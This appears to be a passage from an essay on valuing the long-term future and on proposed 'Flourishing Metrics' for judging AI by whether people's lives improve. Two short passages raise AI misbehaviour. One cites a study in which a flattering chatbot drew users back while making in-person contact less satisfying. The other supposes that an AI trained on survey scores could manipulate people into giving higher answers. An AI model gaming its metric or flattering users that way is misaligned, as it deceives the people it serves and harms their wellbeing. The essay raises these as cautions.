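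*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the factors run only from zero to one, although a future full of suffering could be worse than none. Allowing negative factors would not fix the formula, because multiplying two of them gives a positive result. The low percentages can also mislead. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future with a tiny fraction of the greatest possible value need not be barren or hollow. Someone whose family is healthy and free in the common-sense utopia has a good life, even if we can imagine a better universe.

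Much of the argument about scale depends on the number of possible people. If a galaxy of happy people is billions of times better than one happy solar system, almost any future confined to the solar system looks like a failure. Many people don't count value this way, and those who care mainly about how well each life goes can ignore most of the 36-fold difference. The warning about unnoticed flaws is more widely useful, because it applies to any society that judges itself only by whether its members are satisfied.

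Cave bases a more practical response on the twentieth century, when several governments tried to build ideal societies by force. Soviet leaders, for example, promised plenty from collective farms and helped cause a famine that killed millions. Cave still wants people to decide what changes they hope for from AGI, because otherwise the technology will change society without any aim. MacAskill is warier, and thinks committing to a vision of the future today would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for a safe intermediate state, which he calls "viatopia" in an essay for Forethought.

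A country unsure how people can live well with less work could let some regions shorten the working week, others pay a basic income and others guarantee jobs, and let people move between them. Closing all the professional schools because AI has made their graduates unnecessary would be riskier, since if people later wanted human doctors back, nobody would be left to train them.

### Who would choose the measure of flourishing?

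Companies judge AI mostly by what it can do, how many people use it and how much money it makes. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose judging it by whether people's lives improve. Their "Flourishing Metrics" cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and combine surveys with records of behaviour and public data. A second measure, "Return on Flourishing", compares the improvement an AI system causes with its costs, its risks and what the same resources could have achieved elsewhere.

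The word "caused" makes this difficult because researchers need to know how people would have fared without the AI, and Ruan and colleagues find few studies that show this. They cite one in which people used chatbots for three weeks. Those with a more flattering chatbot became less satisfied with meeting people in person. They were also more likely to return to the chatbot, so a company that measured only use would have counted this as a success.

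Choosing the weights is just as important. Suppose a companion chatbot raises its users' emotional wellbeing by six points and lowers their relational wellbeing by four. With equal weights, it improves their lives by two points. If relational wellbeing counts double, it makes their lives worse by two (6 − 8). Ruan and colleagues would also limit how far any dimension can fall, regardless of gains elsewhere. If the limit were three points, the chatbot would fail under either set of weights, but somebody would have to choose that limit.

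Ruan and colleagues say that the public should help decide what to measure and that outsiders should validate the results. They have not tested the framework in a trial, and they do not want AI systems to use it as a ready-made goal. This caution is wise because an AI trained to raise survey scores could persuade people to give higher answers without improving their lives. It could also learn that people with modest hopes are easier to satisfy.

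No AI company, employer or government should choose the measure alone. An AI company would be tempted to emphasise the dimensions that its products improve. Employers might favour whatever makes staff productive, and one of the three researchers behind the proposal works for WTW, a company that advises employers. Governments also have reasons to leave things out. Bhutan's kings have promoted "gross national happiness" since the 1970s, but around 1990 the state drove out about 100,000 Nepali-speaking residents, whom its later happiness surveys did not include.

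A citizens' assembly would have less to gain from a particular answer, and AI mediators could help it consult far more people. It could publish each dimension of the measure separately, so that people who disagreed with its weights could apply their own. But no set of weights would be right for everyone. A monk, a mother of five and a competitive cyclist can each flourish in ways the other two would hate, and if AI systems used the same measure to guide all three, their lives could gradually become more alike. So the assembly would also have to decide how easily people could opt out of having the measure guide their AI systems.
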